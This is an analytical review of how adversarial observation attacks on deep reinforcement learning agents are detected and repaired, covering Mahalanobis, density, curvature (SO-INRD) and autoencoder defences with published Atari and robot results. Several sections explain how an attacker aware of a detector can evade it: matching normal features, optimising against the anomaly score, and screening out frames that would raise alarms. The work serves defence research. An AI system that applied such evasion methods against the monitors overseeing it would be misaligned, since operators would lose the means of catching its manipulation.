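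The robust version of the detector uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). From the recorded points in a group, the MCD picks the subset, usually about half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume of the cloud of points, so this subset is the most compact. The mean and covariance are then computed from it alone. In the artificial dataset, using these estimates exposes all 14 outliers.

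A dataset of 100 points has about 10²⁹ possible halves, too many to search. The usual algorithm starts from a random half, computes its mean and covariance, uses them to measure the distance of every point in the dataset, and keeps the half with the smallest distances. It repeats these steps until the chosen half stops changing, then starts again from other random halves and keeps the best result.

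Robust estimation should help most when the recordings are contaminated, for example if the detector has to learn while the agent is still training and unusual observations are mixed in with normal ones. It also complicates calibration, because the most compact half of a dataset is less spread out than the whole, so distances measured against it come out too large unless the designer corrects for this. Hardin and Rocke report that even with a correction, chi-squared thresholds often flag too many points, and that the error shrinks only slowly as the dataset grows. They recommend an F distribution with adjusted degrees of freedom.

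### Results on Atari

Zhang, Sun and colleagues report accuracy, the share of states the detector labels correctly, on test sets that are half normal states and half outliers. A detector that guesses or never raises an alarm scores 50%. Accuracy here equals (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate)/2, so doubling it and subtracting 100 gives the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points. The table gives the results for Breakout.

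| Outlier | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, robust | Gap, standard | Gap, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack of size 0.001 | 88.3% | 90.8% | 76.6 | 81.6 |
| Faint random noise | 51.6% | 63.2% | 3.2 | 26.4 |

If the standard detector flagged exactly 5% of normal states, it would have caught about 82% of the gradient attacks and 8% of the noisy frames. That is a high rate of false alarms for an agent that chooses 15 actions a second, averaging one every 1.3 seconds. We can't tell from accuracy at a single threshold how many attacks the detector would still catch if the designer raised the threshold until false alarms were tolerable. We also can't tell whether the robust version separates the two kinds of state better or merely has a more favourable threshold.

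Faint random noise usually does the agent little harm, so missing it is less of a concern. It is more surprising that detection sometimes stayed at chance for frames from other games, which look nothing like Breakout. A likely reason is that the network has learned to extract only what it needs for its own game. It may discard most of what makes the foreign frame unusual, so the remaining features can fall close to an ordinary group. A detector that uses only these features then cannot tell that the frame is foreign, although a simple check of the image itself would have caught it.

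### Why an attack may stand out, and how to hide it

Gradient attacks change the image very little, but they stand out in the features because the attacker chooses the change for its effect on the network. To alter the action, the attacker must move the features far enough that a different action scores highest. An attacker who ignores the detector moves them in whichever direction does this fastest, with no constraint to keep them close to the features of a real state. They may end up between two groups or far beyond one of them.

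Much of the movement may not affect the action. Breakout has four actions, so the agent's choice depends on only three differences between scores, and the features can vary in dozens of other directions without changing it. In image classification, the equivalent detector seems to work well because of these other directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, attribute its good performance to information in the features that does not help distinguish the classes. Using this information helps against an attacker who leaves these directions uncontrolled, but the detector can also flag a change that would not have affected the agent's choice.

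An attacker who knows about the detector can control these features. The score M is a simple function of the features, so the attacker can follow its gradient back to the pixels, just as when attacking the policy. The attacker then searches within the perturbation budget for an observation that changes the policy's action while keeping M below the threshold.

An attacker can, in principle, make the agent choose an action b at the wrong moment while its features look normal to the detector. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest score. Because the scores are weighted sums of the features, the feature vectors for which b wins form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The mean of any collection of points in a convex region also lies inside it. The agent therefore chooses b at μ_b, the mean of all the features recorded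 when it chose b, and the detector's score there is zero, the lowest possible.

The perturbation budget limits how far the attacker can move the features, so it may be impossible to bring them close enough to μ_b. But they only need to be within the threshold distance of it, and the attacker has many more inputs to adjust than the detector has features to check. With a standard Atari agent, the attacker can change 28,224 pixel values to control 50 features. Carlini and Wagner evaded a very similar detector in image classification, which is also discouraging for this defence.

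The experiments in the final version cover classical control problems, Atari games and driving. Its abstract lists random, adversarial and out-of-distribution outliers, but not attackers who know about the detector. The 88–91% on Breakout is therefore evidence about attackers who are unaware of it. It is also unclear whether curvature tests, which examine how the policy's output changes around an observation, work against attackers who know about them.

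### Opponents that produce unusual activations

Activations can reveal an attack even when every observation is accurate, as with the adversarial opponents of Gleave and colleagues. In one of their games, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time by lying in contorted positions and never standing up, while a normal blocker won 47% of the time.

To show that the adversary won through the victim's observations, Gleave and colleagues tested a masked victim, which always observed the opponent at a fixed, typical position. The masked victim beat the adversary 99% of the time. Masking was a handicap against a normal blocker, and the masked victim lost 78% of those games.

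They then fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians to the victim's activations while it played a normal opponent, using 128 activations from two layers of its network. The victim's activations were least probable when it played the adversary, and almost as improbable when it played an opponent that moved at random. Activations against other normal opponents were mostly about as probable as held-out activations against the original one.

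This is promising, but Gleave and colleagues used the mixture to understand the attack and never set an alarm threshold. Two of their results suggest that a threshold would be hard to choose. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, unfamiliar normal opponents produced activations as improbable as those from random movement, so a detector fitted to one opponent could raise an alarm whenever a new normal opponent appeared. Unusual activations were also a poor guide to how much danger the agent was in. The random opponent won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the blocking game, although the victim's activations were nearly as unusual as when it faced the adversary.

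Gleave and colleagues also retrained the victim against the adversary in the blocking game, which cut the adversary's share of wins to about 10%. A victim retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play normal opponents. One retrained against both did better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% before retraining. When they repeated the attack on the retrained victims, they found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first had, but did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

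Gleave and colleagues see some hope in this, because the new adversaries could no longer rely on confusing the victim and had to interfere with it physically. But an activation detector might miss the new tactic. If the retrained victim had learned to expect an opponent on the ground, its activations might look normal until it fell. Gleave and colleagues did not report how unusual the activations were while the victim was being tripped. An adversary could also learn to avoid an activation detector by earning extra reward for keeping the anomaly score low, as Kazari and colleagues' attackers did with a detector that predicted actions.

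### Other models of normal data

The Gaussian is only one way to describe where normal data lie. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues compared eleven standard anomaly detectors on the activations of an agent that drives on a simulated highway and observes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The attacks forced the agent to brake, to speed up constantly or to keep changing lanes. Each detector learned from 500 normal states, one per episode so that they would not resemble one another.

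Eight of the eleven had an AUROC of 1.00 for every attack, and another had 0.99. The MCD did worse, at 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that the data may be skewed, but a simpler explanation is that they had too few recordings. They used all 512 activations from both layers as features, and an invertible covariance matrix for that many features cannot be estimated from 500 recordings. Zhang, Sun and colleagues avoid this by reducing the features to 50.

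The near-perfect scores come from the largest attack budget tested, a Euclidean distance of 3.0 between the true and false observations. For readings between 0 and 1, that is enough to move nine of them from one end of the range to the other, so attacks of this size should be easy to detect.

In a further test, Pintor and colleagues had the car stop safely at the first alarm, which prevented the crashes the attacks had caused. However, they set the detector to flag 10% of normal states, and an episode lasted up to 40 steps. If false alarms were independent, only 1.5% of full-length normal drives would finish without a false alarm. Stopping the car at random on one step in ten would also prevent many crashes, so the test overstates the detector's value. Comparing crash rates at a threshold that lets most normal drives finish would be more informative.

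Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues, in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*, modelled whole transitions (the state, action, next state and reward) instead of the policy's activations. A transition has a high density if many recorded transitions lie near it. The detector flags any transition whose density is lower than that of every recorded transition. A second component then replaces the suspect state with an average of the next states from similar recorded transitions.

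Their motivation was automated trading, where false market data could cost a firm millions, but they tested the method on four small standard problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The false observations contained random noise, although two of the three attacks timed it for moments when it would do the most damage. The noise was also large. In the cart problem, it could shift the reported position by nearly half a unit, while the cart typically moves a few hundredths of a unit per step.

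When the experimenters restored the true state after each detected attack, three of the density models achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on normal and attacked states) above 90% in every problem, with the right data scaling. The results were worse when the system had to repair observations itself. A mixture of Gaussians that had detected attacks on the cart agent without error left the agent worse off than no defence under all three attacks. Villanueva and colleagues explain that the mixture had fitted the recordings too closely, so it treated slightly imperfect repairs as new attacks. Against the attack that struck at high-value moments, often many steps in a row, none of their methods recovered much of the cart agent's performance, because errors carried over from one repair to the next.

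They avoided neural networks in the detector because they reasoned that an attacker who can fool one network can fool two. That removes one weakness, but an attacker, unlike random noise, can also search for points of high density under a mixture of Gaussians. They also chose each detector's settings based on its results against the attacks, so the method depends on examples of attacks more than its threshold rule suggests.

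### Is the assumed attacker realistic?

Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this line of work and single out an earlier version of the Mahalanobis detector. They describe it as ordinary anomaly detection on feature vectors, with reinforcement learning only supplying the data. It scores each observation separately and does not use the order in which they arrive, whereas sequence autoencoders do. They add that noise is easy to simulate and train against, and that existing vision models could probably recognise a frame from the wrong game. They also call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can alter observations directly and compute gradients through the agent's network.

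The point about order is fair, and the results for foreign frames support the suspicion that a network trained to play one game is unsuited to recognising another. The point about the attacker is only partly right. Direct access to the observations is a strong assumption, as Gleave and colleagues also argued, but gradients are easier to obtain, because an attacker can compute them on a similar network and transfer the attack, though this usually weakens it.

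Another problem is that the attacker in these tests has full access to the policy but does not know about the detector or how the policy's features normally look, which is the easiest case for the defender. This combination is odd, because anyone who has the policy's weights can run the agent in normal conditions, record its features and fit much the same Gaussians as the defender.

Müller and colleagues would rather test detectors on events from the agent's environment, such as road workers or an unknown traffic sign, and suggest that another learning agent might eventually produce the anomalies. They also note that a manufacturer may refuse access to a robot's network to protect a trade secret. Without that access, an operator could still model transitions, as Villanueva and colleagues do, but could not fit a detector to the network's activations.

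## Testing the curvature of the policy around each observation

A detector can also check how the policy responds when the observation changes slightly. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) introduces a method called SO-INRD, for second-order identification of non-robust directions. It moves each observation a short way in a direction that should make the agent less sure of its action, then compares the agent's actual loss of confidence with the loss predicted from the slope at the starting point. The difference depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.

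### One number per observation

The method starts from the *cost* of a state s, given a target distribution τ over actions:

J(s, τ) = −Σₐ τ(a) log π(a | s)

The detector sets τ to the distribution with all its weight on the action the agent currently prefers. The loss is then −log p, where p is the probability the policy assigns to that action. It is 0 when p is 1 and 0.69 when p is 0.5.

Let g be the gradient of this cost, which lists how fast the cost changes with each pixel. The detector takes the step η = α sign(g)/‖g‖₂, where α sets the step size. This moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the cost. The first-order prediction of the new cost is J(s) + g·η, and the score is the actual cost minus this prediction:

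L = J(s + η) − [J(s) + g·η]

Both costs refer to the action the agent preferred before the step.

Suppose an agent gives its preferred action a probability of 0.80, so the loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.223, and the gradient predicts that the step will add 0.100, bringing the loss to 0.323. On a normal frame the probability might fall to 0.76, a loss of 0.274, which gives a score of 0.274 − 0.323 = −0.049. On an attacked frame it might fall to 0.65, a loss of 0.431, which gives a score of 0.431 − 0.323 = 0.108.

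To calibrate the detector, the designer runs the agent without attacks and records the mean and standard deviation of L. The detector flags any frame whose score is more than t standard deviations from the mean. If the mean is −0.05, the standard deviation 0.04 and t is 3, it accepts scores between −0.17 and 0.07, so it flags the attacked frame above. The designer can choose t so that the detector flags a given share of normal frames, such as 1%. At 15 actions a second, a 1% rate still produces a false alarm about every seven seconds on average.

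SO-INRD therefore learns the normal range of one number and has no model of what normal observations look like. It needs far less data than MDX, which has to estimate 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances for every action. But it needs the policy's weights to compute the gradient, and it would miss a strange image with ordinary curvature. Detectors for other models also use curvature. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* combines it with a second measure to find attacked images, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines whether the curvature at a single input can be used to detect inputs unlike the training data.

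For small steps, L is about ½ηᵀHη, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen leave out the ½, which doesn't affect the ranking of frames.) They would ideally measure the most negative eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the direction where the cost bends downwards most. But with 28,224 pixel values per observation, H has about 800 million entries, so SO-INRD instead uses one gradient and two runs of the policy. L also depends on the size of the gradient, though, because the step grows as the gradient shrinks. Halving the gradient at the same curvature roughly quadruples the score.

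Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tested a simpler method, FO-INRD, which adds random noise to the observation and records the change in cost. If the cost were linear nearby, this change would average zero on both normal and attacked frames. The averages differed, which led them to the second-order method. In a quadratic approximation, the average change is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of H, so FO-INRD also measures curvature, but less precisely, because the change from a single random step includes the effect of the slope, which SO-INRD subtracts.

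### Why an attack might have unusual curvature

The theoretical argument treats the attacker as someone solving an optimisation problem. The attacker wants a false observation s that makes the agent choose some wrong action, so that the cost J(s, τ) is low for a τ that favours this action. The false observation must also stay close to the true one, s₀. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen write this as minimising

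f(s) = J(s, τ) + D(s)

where D is a convex measure of the distance from s₀. They assume that the attacker's search ends at a local minimum s*, so that no small further change would lower f.

Their Proposition 3.4 states that if the Hessian of D has no eigenvalue above c, the Hessian of J at s* has no eigenvalue below −c. The attacker's search ends at s*, a local minimum of f, so f cannot bend downwards there in any direction. Let v be the direction in which J bends downwards most, with curvature λ. Along v, the curvature of f is λ plus the curvature of D, which is at most c. This sum cannot be negative, so λ ≥ −c.

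The gradients of J and D also cancel at s*. If D is (c/2)‖s − s₀‖², the gradient of J points from the false observation back to the true one. The detector's step uses only the signs of the gradient, so its direction differs slightly, but it still tends to undo the attack. This may be why the cost of the false action often rises faster than predicted.

Nothing similar limits the curvature at normal observations, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the observations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen expect stronger negative curvature there, but the proposition doesn't prove it. They support it with measurements, in which normal frames had mostly negative scores close together and attacked frames had clearly higher ones. The proposition also concerns the action the attacker chose, whereas the detector uses the action the agent prefers on the observed frame. These actions match only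 if the attack has worked.

Second derivatives are also poorly suited to the networks that usually play Atari games, which are piecewise linear. If a softmax turns their outputs into probabilities, the cost is convex within each linear piece, so it has no negative curvature there on any frame, normal or attacked. Negative scores can arise only when the step crosses between pieces. However, a version of the argument works without second derivatives. If D is the squared distance above, and f has zero gradient at s* and is no lower at s* + η than at s*, then substituting D into f(s* + η) ≥ f(s*) gives L ≥ −(c/2)‖η‖². This requires s* to be the best observation within the detector's whole step, which is a stronger assumption if the step is large.

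### Results in seven Atari games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the detectors on double DQN agents in seven games. They compared the results with those of a detector that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann designed for image classifiers in 2019. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that this detector makes several noisy copies of an image and applies a statistical test to the network's *logits*, its outputs before they become probabilities. The table gives the lowest and highest true positive rates over the seven games, at a false positive rate of 1%, against attackers who ignored the detectors.

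| Attack | SO-INRD | FO-INRD | Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.994–1.000 | 0.413–0.990 | 0.264–0.911 |
| FGSM, repeated with momentum | 0.910–1.000 | 0.470–0.991 | 0.499–0.929 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.865–1.000 | 0.574–0.997 | 0.517–0.925 |
| DeepFool | 0.860–0.996 | 0.268–0.936 | 0.234–0.611 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.713–0.988 | 0.119–0.785 | 0.004–0.118 |
| Elastic net | 0.687–0.943 | 0.212–0.743 | 0.014–0.210 |

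SO-INRD did best in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack, and FO-INRD was slightly ahead in the other two. The Carlini-Wagner results are the most impressive, because the detector of Roth and colleagues caught almost none of these attacks in most games.

SO-INRD detected FGSM almost every time and had most trouble with the Carlini-Wagner and elastic net attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because those two attacks fit its assumption about the attacker best. Carlini-Wagner comes close to the assumed attacker because it minimises a weighted cost plus the squared distance from the true observation, although it uses a modified cost and the search may stop before it reaches a minimum. The elastic net attack adds a term that favours changing fewer pixels. FGSM takes a single step, so it need not end at a local minimum.

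Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks violate the assumption. They argue that the FGSM family and DeepFool implicitly solve a similar problem, because they also keep the false observation close to the true one. But the best observation within a fixed limit may lie at the limit, where the cost function could still be falling, and the proof doesn't cover that case. A simpler explanation for the order may be that Carlini-Wagner and elastic net look for the smallest change that works, and smaller changes are harder to detect.

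### Attacks that nobody optimised for the frame

The proposition does not apply to an attacker who never searches around the current observation, such as one who uses the universal perturbations of Tekgul and colleagues.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) went further and used ordinary image changes that require no knowledge of the policy. In Pong, blurring the frames or shifting them by a pixel or two reduced the score to −21, the worst possible, and rotating them by three degrees reduced it to −20.6. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to −20.8. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees reduced the average score to 2, compared with 15 under Carlini-Wagner. The strength of each change varied from game to game, and a shift can alter individual pixels by far more than a small perturbation budget allows. These changes may still produce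 unusual curvature scores, but the argument about local minima gives no reason to expect it.

A trained attacker raises the same problem within a small perturbation budget. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to produce each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and perturbations. The training objective balances the attack's effect on the agent's actions against the size of the perturbations, averaged over the training data, so individual frames need not be at a local minimum. In Breakout, this attack reduced a DQN agent's score from 356 to 6.6, while FGSM reduced it to 34.

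The choice of attack can matter a lot, as results from a related detector for image classifiers show. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, take further attack steps from the image they are checking and measure how consistently the gradients point the same way. If the image already contains an attack of the same kind, the new steps continue it and the gradients agree more. On small colour photographs, the detector caught 79% of cases of one common iterative attack when changes were limited to 16 grey levels and 32% when the limit was 8, at false positive rates of 1.1% and 1.5%. It caught none when the limit was 4. The method also works only when the attack and the test match in several ways, such as the loss and the type of distance limit, and Zhou and Patel say that it is insensitive to Carlini-Wagner attacks. SO-INRD is less specialised, since it does detect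 those, but it was tested only on attacks that use the policy's gradients on each frame.

### Attackers who optimise against the curvature test

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested two attacks designed to evade detection. The first was *feature matching*, which Tramèr and colleagues had used to break Roth and colleagues' detector. The attacker alters the observation until the network's logits match those of a normal observation that leads to a different action. In six games, this cut that detector's true positive rate to between 0.6% and 1.6%, so it flagged attacked frames about as often as normal ones. SO-INRD still caught between 86% and 99% of attacked frames. It measures how the logits change around an observation, and an attacker can match the logits at one point without matching how they change nearby.

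SO-INRD's success against feature matching is weak evidence of robustness, because feature matching was a poor attack on it. In Seaquest, the detector caught 96% of the feature-matching attacks but only 72% of the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks, which were not designed to evade it. Boxing and Robotank show the same pattern.

The second attack was stronger. It added the detector's score to the Carlini-Wagner objective, so that the attacker minimised

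w·J(s) + ‖s − s₀‖² + λL(s)

where w and λ are weights. The sign function in the detector's step has no useful gradient, so the attacker replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen ran up to 30,000 iterations and searched over the learning rate, λ and other settings. For FO-INRD, whose noise is random, the attacker averaged the objective over 50 noise samples. The table compares the true positive rates with those for ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks, again at a 1% false positive rate.

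| Game | SO-INRD, unaware | SO-INRD, aware | FO-INRD, unaware | FO-INRD, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 0.910 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.346 |
| RoadRunner | 0.988 | 0.849 | 0.594 | 0.348 |
| Alien | 0.945 | 0.445 | 0.642 | 0.351 |
| Seaquest | 0.723 | 0.381 | 0.516 | 0.193 |
| Boxing | 0.856 | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.621 |
| Pong | 0.850 | 0.712 | 0.494 | 0.325 |
| Robotank | 0.713 | 0.657 | 0.119 | 0.097 |

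Averaged over the games, the share of attacked frames that SO-INRD missed rose from 15% with the unaware attacker to 37% with the aware one. A game's result against the unaware attacker poorly predicted its result against the aware one. Alien had the second-highest rate against the unaware attacker and the second-lowest against the aware one, while the rate in Robotank hardly changed.

These figures cover only attacks that kept at least 90% of their impact. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set this limit because their search showed that attacks which were harder to detect also changed the agent's action less often. They report no results for an attacker willing to give up more impact. In Pong, an attack that takes an agent from +21 to −21 lowers its score by 42 points. An attack that did half as much damage would still reduce the agent to an even game, and might be much harder to detect. A defender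 needs to know how detection varies with damage, and the experiments give only one point on that curve.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen see the results as a sign of a fundamental trade-off between attacking the agent and keeping L low, and cite Proposition 3.4. The proposition supports this only to a limited extent, because it describes an attacker who minimises J + D. The aware attacker minimises a function that also includes L, and may accept a larger change to the observation in return for a normal score.

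The attack could probably be better, too. Tramèr and colleagues advise against extra loss terms unless they are necessary. This attack's extra term rewards the lowest possible L, although the detector also flags scores that are too low. An attacker could instead penalise only scores outside the accepted range and put the remaining effort into changing the action, but nobody knows how much this would help.

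However, 30,000 iterations per frame is far too slow for an attack during play, when the agent acts every 67 milliseconds. An attacker would need a faster method, such as training a perturbation network with L in its loss.

### What 38% per frame means over ten frames

The lowest rate in the table, 0.381 in Seaquest, may be less worrying if the attack has to last many frames. Each attacked frame passes with probability 0.619. If the frames are independent, the chance that ten in a row pass is 0.619¹⁰, or about 0.8%.

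A single alarm in ten frames is weak evidence of an attack, though, because ten normal frames also produce at least one about 10% of the time. Requiring two alarms would be better. If we again assume independence, this rule would catch 94% of the ten-frame attacks and flag only 0.4% of normal ten-frame periods.

But the observations are probably not independent. Consecutive observations share three of the four frames in the agent's stack, so a detector that misses one attacked observation is likely to miss the next. The perturbations may also be alike, since Korkmaz cites earlier work in which different states shared the same adversarial directions. In *RoAd-RL*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) found that averaging recent observations usually helped more than taking their median, and inferred that the perturbations stayed correlated over time.

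If the ten frames amounted to only three independent chances of detection, all ten would pass about 24% of the time. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either all ten or none, they would pass 62% of the time. The published rates are averages over frames, so they don't determine where the true figure lies in this range.

SO-INRD involves no randomness, so an attacker who knows the detector can compute each false observation's score before sending it, and show the agent the true frame whenever the false one would raise an alarm. The detector would then flag none of the attacked frames, even though its measured detection rate against the unfiltered attack was 38%. In Seaquest, the attacker could still alter up to 62% of the frames. FO-INRD's random noise makes such screening less reliable, but FO-INRD detects fewer attacks even without screening.

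Screening would reduce the attack's impact, perhaps by more than the 10% that the experiment allowed. The reduction could be small if the right frames get through, as Kos and Song's timed attacks suggest. If three altered frames are enough, all three pass 24% of the time, even without screening and when each frame passes or fails independently of the others.

### Has anyone else tested it?

No other team appears to have published a test of SO-INRD. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists it among the detectors for reinforcement learning and describes detection as a way to skip altered observations, which suits tasks where the agent doesn't have to act on every observation.

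The benchmark by Mohan and colleagues includes no curvature detector, though it would have been a natural place for such a test. Its defences receive only the observations, so SO-INRD, which needs the policy's gradient, would not fit. Its one detector compares each observation with statistics of recent ones and replaces those it flags with the last clean observation. On a scale where 1 is the performance of an undisturbed agent, a DQN agent landing a simulated spacecraft under FGSM scored 0.79 with no defence and −2.02 with this detector. In a driving task, the detector lowered the score of an agent that the attacks had barely affected from 1.00 to 0.15.

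## Reconstructing the observation sequence and repairing it

An agent that falls back on its last clean observation is acting on outdated information. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, try to recover the current observation instead. A detector network looks for false observations, and a denoiser network estimates the true observation behind each one the detector flags.

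### Reconstruction as a test of normality

Both networks are autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses the input into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. The code can't hold everything, so a network trained on normal data learns to preserve mainly the patterns in that data, such as how a robot's knee bends while its hip swings forward. An observation that breaks these patterns tends to be rebuilt inaccurately, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

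Xiong and colleagues use a *recurrent variational* autoencoder. "Recurrent" means that the network keeps a memory, which it updates at every step, so the reconstruction depends on the earlier observations too. The same knee angle may be normal at one point in a stride and impossible at another. "Variational" means that the encoder produces a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and the network then draws the code at random from that Gaussian. Training maximises

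L = E[log p(oₜ | zₜ)] − KL(q(zₜ | oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ))

where oₜ is the observation, zₜ is the code, and both networks' memories are left out of the notation. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes whose distribution q differs from a reference Gaussian p, which has a variance of 1 and a mean that can move with the observations. To store a fine detail, the encoder has to make the variance small, and that is expensive. Reducing one variance from 1 to 0.01 costs about 1.8 even if the mean matches the reference exactly.

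The detector trains only on sequences that the agent recorded without attacks. It raises an alarm when the largest reconstruction error in any coordinate exceeds a threshold C:

maxᵢ |oₜ,ᵢ − o′ₜ,ᵢ| > C

Here o′ₜ is the reconstruction. Averaging the error over all coordinates could hide an error in just a few of them, much as the average pixel error in Pong can be low even when the ball is missing.

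### Making attacked data without attacking a robot

The denoiser has the same structure, but unlike the detector, it needs examples of attacks to learn its reconstructions. It trains on pairs, with a false observation as the input and the true one as the target. Collecting these pairs by attacking a real robot would mean letting it fall over, so Xiong and colleagues take recordings of normal operation and compute what an attacker would have shown the agent at each step. This requires only the policy and an estimate of the return from each action, and the robot never acts on a false observation.

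The designer can also add a penalty when the policy acts differently on the repaired false observation than on the repaired true one. This trains the denoiser to remove the errors that change the policy's actions, while the policy's weights stay fixed.

A drawback of computing the attacks offline is that the denoiser is trained on manipulated recordings of normal strides and few, if any, of a robot that is already stumbling. If an attack gets through for a few steps, the robot may reach states that the denoiser was not trained on.

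### One observation through the system

Suppose a robot has three joint readings, the attacker may change each by up to 0.15, and the alarm threshold is 0.08. These numbers are invented.

| | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True observation | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Its reconstruction | 0.48 | −0.21 | 0.13 |
| False observation | 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| Its reconstruction | 0.55 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
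| Denoiser's estimate | 0.52 | −0.23 | 0.08 |

Without an attack, the largest reconstruction error is 0.03, so the policy receives the observation unchanged. Under attack, the largest error is 0.11, which triggers the alarm. The policy then receives the denoiser's estimate, which is within 0.03 of the true value in every coordinate.

Suppose the attacker changes each reading by only 0.07, and the largest reconstruction error is 0.05. This is below the threshold, so the denoiser never runs and the policy acts on the false observation. Lowering the threshold would catch this attack, but it would also send more unaltered observations to the denoiser, which introduces small errors into them.

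### Five robots and four attacks

Xiong and colleagues tested the defence on five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. For each robot they used a PPO policy, which samples its actions from a learned distribution, and a TD3 policy, which always takes the same action for the same observation. The perturbation budget was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.1 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the others.

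The *opposite* attack moves the policy's action as far as possible from its original choice. The *Q-function* attack looks for the false observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated return. Both can run on recordings, so they supplied the denoiser's training data. The *enchanting* attack uses a planner to find a harmful sequence of actions, then alters the observation so that the policy takes the first one. It plans again at the next step.

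The *optimal* attack comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. If the policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which an action is a choice of false observation and the reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The attacker can therefore be trained like any other agent and needs no access to the policy's gradients. On Ant and HalfCheetah, this attack made undefended robots run backwards. (It is optimal only in theory, since a neural network has to approximate the solution.)

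All four attackers struck only when the agent's value estimate was low, for instance when the robot was close to falling. Kos and Song's attacker had instead waited until the estimate was high. The table shows some of the results against attackers that ignored the defence.

| Agent and attack | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, defence | Denoiser's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
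| HalfCheetah-TD3, opposite | 9,790 | 1,770 | 8,946 | 0.049 |
| Hopper-TD3, opposite | 3,607 | 390 | 2,219 | 0.030 |
| Walker2d-PPO, optimal | 4,007 | −38 | 1,393 | 0.033 |
| Ant-PPO, enchanting | 5,698 | 196 | 5,497 | 0.026 |
| Ant-PPO, Q-function | 5,698 | −157 | 1,042 | 0.024 |
| Humanoid-PPO, enchanting | 4,568 | 396 | 1,695 | 0.050 |

The defence raised the reward in all 40 combinations of agent and attack, but by very different amounts. The detector missed few attacked observations, so it was not the weak part. Its miss rate rounded to 0% in 25 of the 40 combinations, including all six rows above, and was highest, at 8%, for Humanoid-TD3 under the opposite attack.

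The detector flagged about 1% of normal observations for eight of the ten agents and 5% for the other two. Even 1% means about ten false alarms in a full episode of 1,000 steps, which is too many for a system that stops at each alarm. Here a false alarm only replaces a true observation with an estimate of it, and the defended agents kept between 91% and 100% of their normal reward. The acceptable false positive rate therefore depends heavily on what the system does after an alarm.

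False alarms were more common during some attacks. For Hopper-TD3 under the opposite attack, the published F1 score of 0.82 and miss rate of zero imply that about three in ten alarms were false. One possible reason is that the detector's memory still contained false observations after the attacker paused.

### Small average errors, large losses

The difference between the two Ant-PPO rows is hard to explain by the average quality of the repair. The denoiser's mean error was almost the same under both attacks, yet the robot earned a reward of 5,497 under the enchanting attack and 1,042 under the Q-function attack, even though the denoiser had trained on the Q-function attack and not on the enchanting attack.

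A result by Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, suggests why the mean error is a poor guide. They show that, for a sufficiently smooth policy, the largest loss in value over all states is at most

ζ · max ‖s − f(ŝ)‖₂

where f(ŝ) is the repaired observation, ζ is a constant, and the maximum is over all true states s and permitted false observations ŝ. The bound depends on the worst repair. A denoiser can have a small average error over 111 coordinates and thousands of steps, and still be wrong about the one joint that matters as the robot loses its balance.

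Like Villanueva and colleagues, Luu and colleagues avoid defending one neural network with another. They round each coordinate of the observation to the nearest of a few learned values. If those values are 0.2 and 0.6, an attacker who can change a reading by at most 0.1 can't stop a true reading of 0.25 from rounding to 0.2. But the attacker can push a reading of 0.38 past the boundary at 0.4, so that it rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.2. The agent also has to learn from rounded observations, so an operator can't simply add this defence to an existing policy.

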